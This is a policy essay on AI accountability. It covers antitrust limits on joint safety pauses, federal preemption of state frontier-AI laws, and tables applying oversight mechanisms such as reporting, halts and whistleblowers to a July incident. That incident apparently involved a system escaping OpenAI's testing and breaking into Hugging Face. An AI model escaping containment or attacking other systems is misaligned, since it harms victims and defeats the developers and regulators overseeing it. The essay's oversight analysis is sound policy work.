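A pause that every developer joined would avoid this problem, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Several AI executives have supported measures that Senator Hawley says would exempt them from that law. MeriTalk reports that Hawley opposes an exemption, saying "No to them colluding any further."

The argument for an antitrust exemption is that competition adds to the danger. Suppose two developers would each lose $100 million if both delayed a model for a month to test it, but either would lose $500 million by delaying alone. Both might prefer delaying together to rushing together, but neither will delay unless the other promises to do the same. The law may not accept safety as a justification for such a promise. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that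 price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court held that this could not justify a ban on competitive bidding.

The argument against cooperation is that companies have used it to avoid spending money on safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. AI developers could likewise agree on a weak safeguard so that none has to compete by offering a better one. They might also use a pause to protect their lead over smaller companies.

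Sharing safety information is the easy case, and the Justice Department can already tell companies in advance whether it would object. Hawley's objection is much stronger against a private agreement to delay. A government order to every developer would achieve the same pause without letting the companies negotiate it. If events moved too fast for an order, a regulator could approve a joint delay of, say, 30 days, provided the agreement was public and did not cover prices, pay or hiring.

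### Preemption as a choice of forum

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, determines who may judge companies as well as how much regulation they face, though people usually debate it in terms of the amount of regulation. If Congress displaces a state's safety law, the state attorney general can no longer enforce it.

| | One federal rule | Federal minimum with stricter state laws | State law alone |
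|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Federal agencies and courts | Federal and state authorities | State authorities |
| Main advantage | One standard, and one place for experts and secrets | A second forum if the first does nothing | States can act without waiting for Congress |
| Main danger | Nobody acts if the federal government is unwilling | Several penalties for one failure | Gaps between states, and small staffs |
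| Closest example | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act | The position in December 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a rewrite that would displace only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and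 colleagues report that Obernolte, a Republican, has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

Lieu also wants stricter state laws to remain in force and is drafting his own bill on testing and audits. His Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it excludes both incidents during "structured testing" and systems that the company does not offer to others, so it would probably not have covered the July break-in.

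The frontier laws of California and New York apply to a handful of rich companies and impose nearly the same duties, so complying with both should cost little more than complying with one. Supporters of a single federal rule say that a patchwork of state laws is expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws in general would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on that assumption.

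The better argument for a federal forum is that a catastrophe would not stop at a state border. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, accepts this and would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, while states handle matters like fraud and children's safety. This division makes sense if the federal government is willing to act. In February the White House told Utah's Senate that Fiefia's frontier safety bill was "unfixable", and the bill died there, according to *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

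A federal minimum with stricter state laws therefore seems the best arrangement, because a developer would then face several enforcers instead of one. To keep punishment proportionate, each court should take account of what the developer has already paid for the same failure.

Congress would still have to say who decides whether a state law is stricter, a problem that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. One law might require a report within 72 hours but only after an injury, while another might allow 15 days but also cover near misses. Comparing the laws duty by duty would resolve such conflicts, since the developer could follow the shorter deadline and the broader list of events. State law should stay in force until a court rules on any dispute.

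State attorneys general would keep some power even under the original bill, which would not override laws of general application. California's suit relies on two such laws, so it could probably continue. But the state would lose much of its power to demand reports and safety frameworks, and would more often have to wait for harm before acting.

The three speakers on the panel Keith describes doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year. Even with their new majorities, Democrats will not have the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. For now, states are the main forum in the United States by default.

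### Running the July incident again

The table applies the mechanisms to the Hugging Face break-in, assuming that a well-designed version of each had been in force since January 2026. Its entries are reasoning, not findings.

| Mechanism | First warning signs, 26 May to 27 June | Escape, 5 to 13 July | Discovery, 16 to 20 July | Disclosure, from 21 July | Repair, from August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
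| Named decision owner | On-call staff send the June alert to someone who can stop the run | Owner must answer objections before the 7 July restart | Little effect | Investigators know whom to question | Owner signs for each fix |
| Embedded evaluator | Asks managers about the message board | Can object to the restart, but not block it | Helps staff read the logs | Publishes its own account | Tests the fixes |
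| Incident reporting | OpenAI lists the traffic in a monthly report | OpenAI reports the compromised server by 8 July | Regulator connects the two companies' reports | OpenAI warns other victims | Regulator demands an explanation of the cause |
| Whistleblower protection | An engineer can go to the regulator if managers dismiss the traffic | The same, for the restart | Little effect | Staff can correct a misleading account | Staff can report a fix that exists only on paper |
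| Power to halt | Probably none, as the evidence is thin | Regulator can stop OpenAI's tests after the report | Regulator can stop similar tests elsewhere | Little effect | Regulator lifts the halt after an outside check |
| Liability and insurance | Insurer demands isolation before covering the tests | Only OpenAI's fear of paying | Little effect | Courts order OpenAI to produce records | OpenAI pays victims, and its premium rises |
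| Publicity | None, as outsiders do not know | None | Hugging Face's notice alerts other companies | Customers and staff demand answers | Weak, unless a rival is visibly safer |

The best opportunity to prevent the attack on Hugging Face was between 5 July, when staff found the compromised server, and 11 July, when the attack began. A report on 8 July would have left the regulator three days. The regulator would have needed to receive the report on time, understand it, and order a halt before the attack. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance of all three succeeding would be about 34 per cent. If an embedded evaluator had the same 34 per cent chance of persuading OpenAI to stop voluntarily, the chance that at least one of them succeeded would be about 57 per cent. The real gain from adding the evaluator would be smaller, because both depend on OpenAI's staff noticing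 the problem.

These percentages are invented, and hindsight makes the exercise look easier than it would have been, because the on-call staff in June did not know which alert would matter. Still, the exercise suggests focusing first on how the company responds in the hours after an alert, because the regulator, the evaluator and the whistleblower can do little until someone there recognises the danger. Lawsuits and publicity come too late to stop the attack, but they can keep pressure on the company to make repairs after its attention has moved on.

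### Measuring success

Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that an accountability system works, because catastrophes would be rare even without one. A legislature needs indicators that change sooner, and it should expect companies to manipulate them.

| Measure | Sign of improvement | How a company could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to disclosure | Victims and the regulator hear within days | Start the clock late, or send a notice that says almost nothing | Count from the first relevant log entry, and list the facts a notice must contain |
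| Decisions changed after a challenge | Objections sometimes alter a plan | Put obvious flaws in plans so that staff can object to them | Have an outsider read a random sample of the objections |
| Repeated failures | The same cause does not recur | Describe each recurrence as a new problem | Have the regulator classify causes |
| Results of surprise re-checks | Findings match the company's own reports | Learn the date, or show inspectors an unusually tidy system | Draw dates and systems by lot, and keep copies of past versions |

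OpenAI's delays in 2026, which ranged from 10 days for Hugging Face to more than three months for Medicare, are a starting point for the first measure. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that developers publish how long they take to build a system and how long to check it. A company could understate its build time by leaving out early work, so an auditor would need to define when building starts.

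Surprise re-checks deserve the most weight because the company has the least control over them. If reporting works, the number of reported incidents should rise at first, so that number deserves little weight.

Laws that start on different dates can help show what causes an improvement. New York's reporting duty begins in January 2027, a year after California's and with a much shorter deadline. Researchers could compare incidents that the New York law covers with incidents that it does not, rather than comparing companies in the two states, because the same developers operate in both. Suppose the typical reporting delay falls from 40 days to 5 for covered incidents, and from 40 to 25 for the rest. The delay falls by 35 days in the first group and 15 in the second, so the law's estimated effect is a reduction of 20 days.

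That estimate would be too high if companies neglected the incidents that the law leaves out, and too low if the law made them faster at reporting everything. There may also be so few incidents that one slow case changes the result. A federal law that took effect everywhere on the same day would make comparison harder, but Congress could phase in the surprise re-checks by randomly choosing which of each developer's test environments to inspect in the first year. New York should ask developers for the dates of their 2026 incidents before its law takes effect, because otherwise there will be nothing to compare with.
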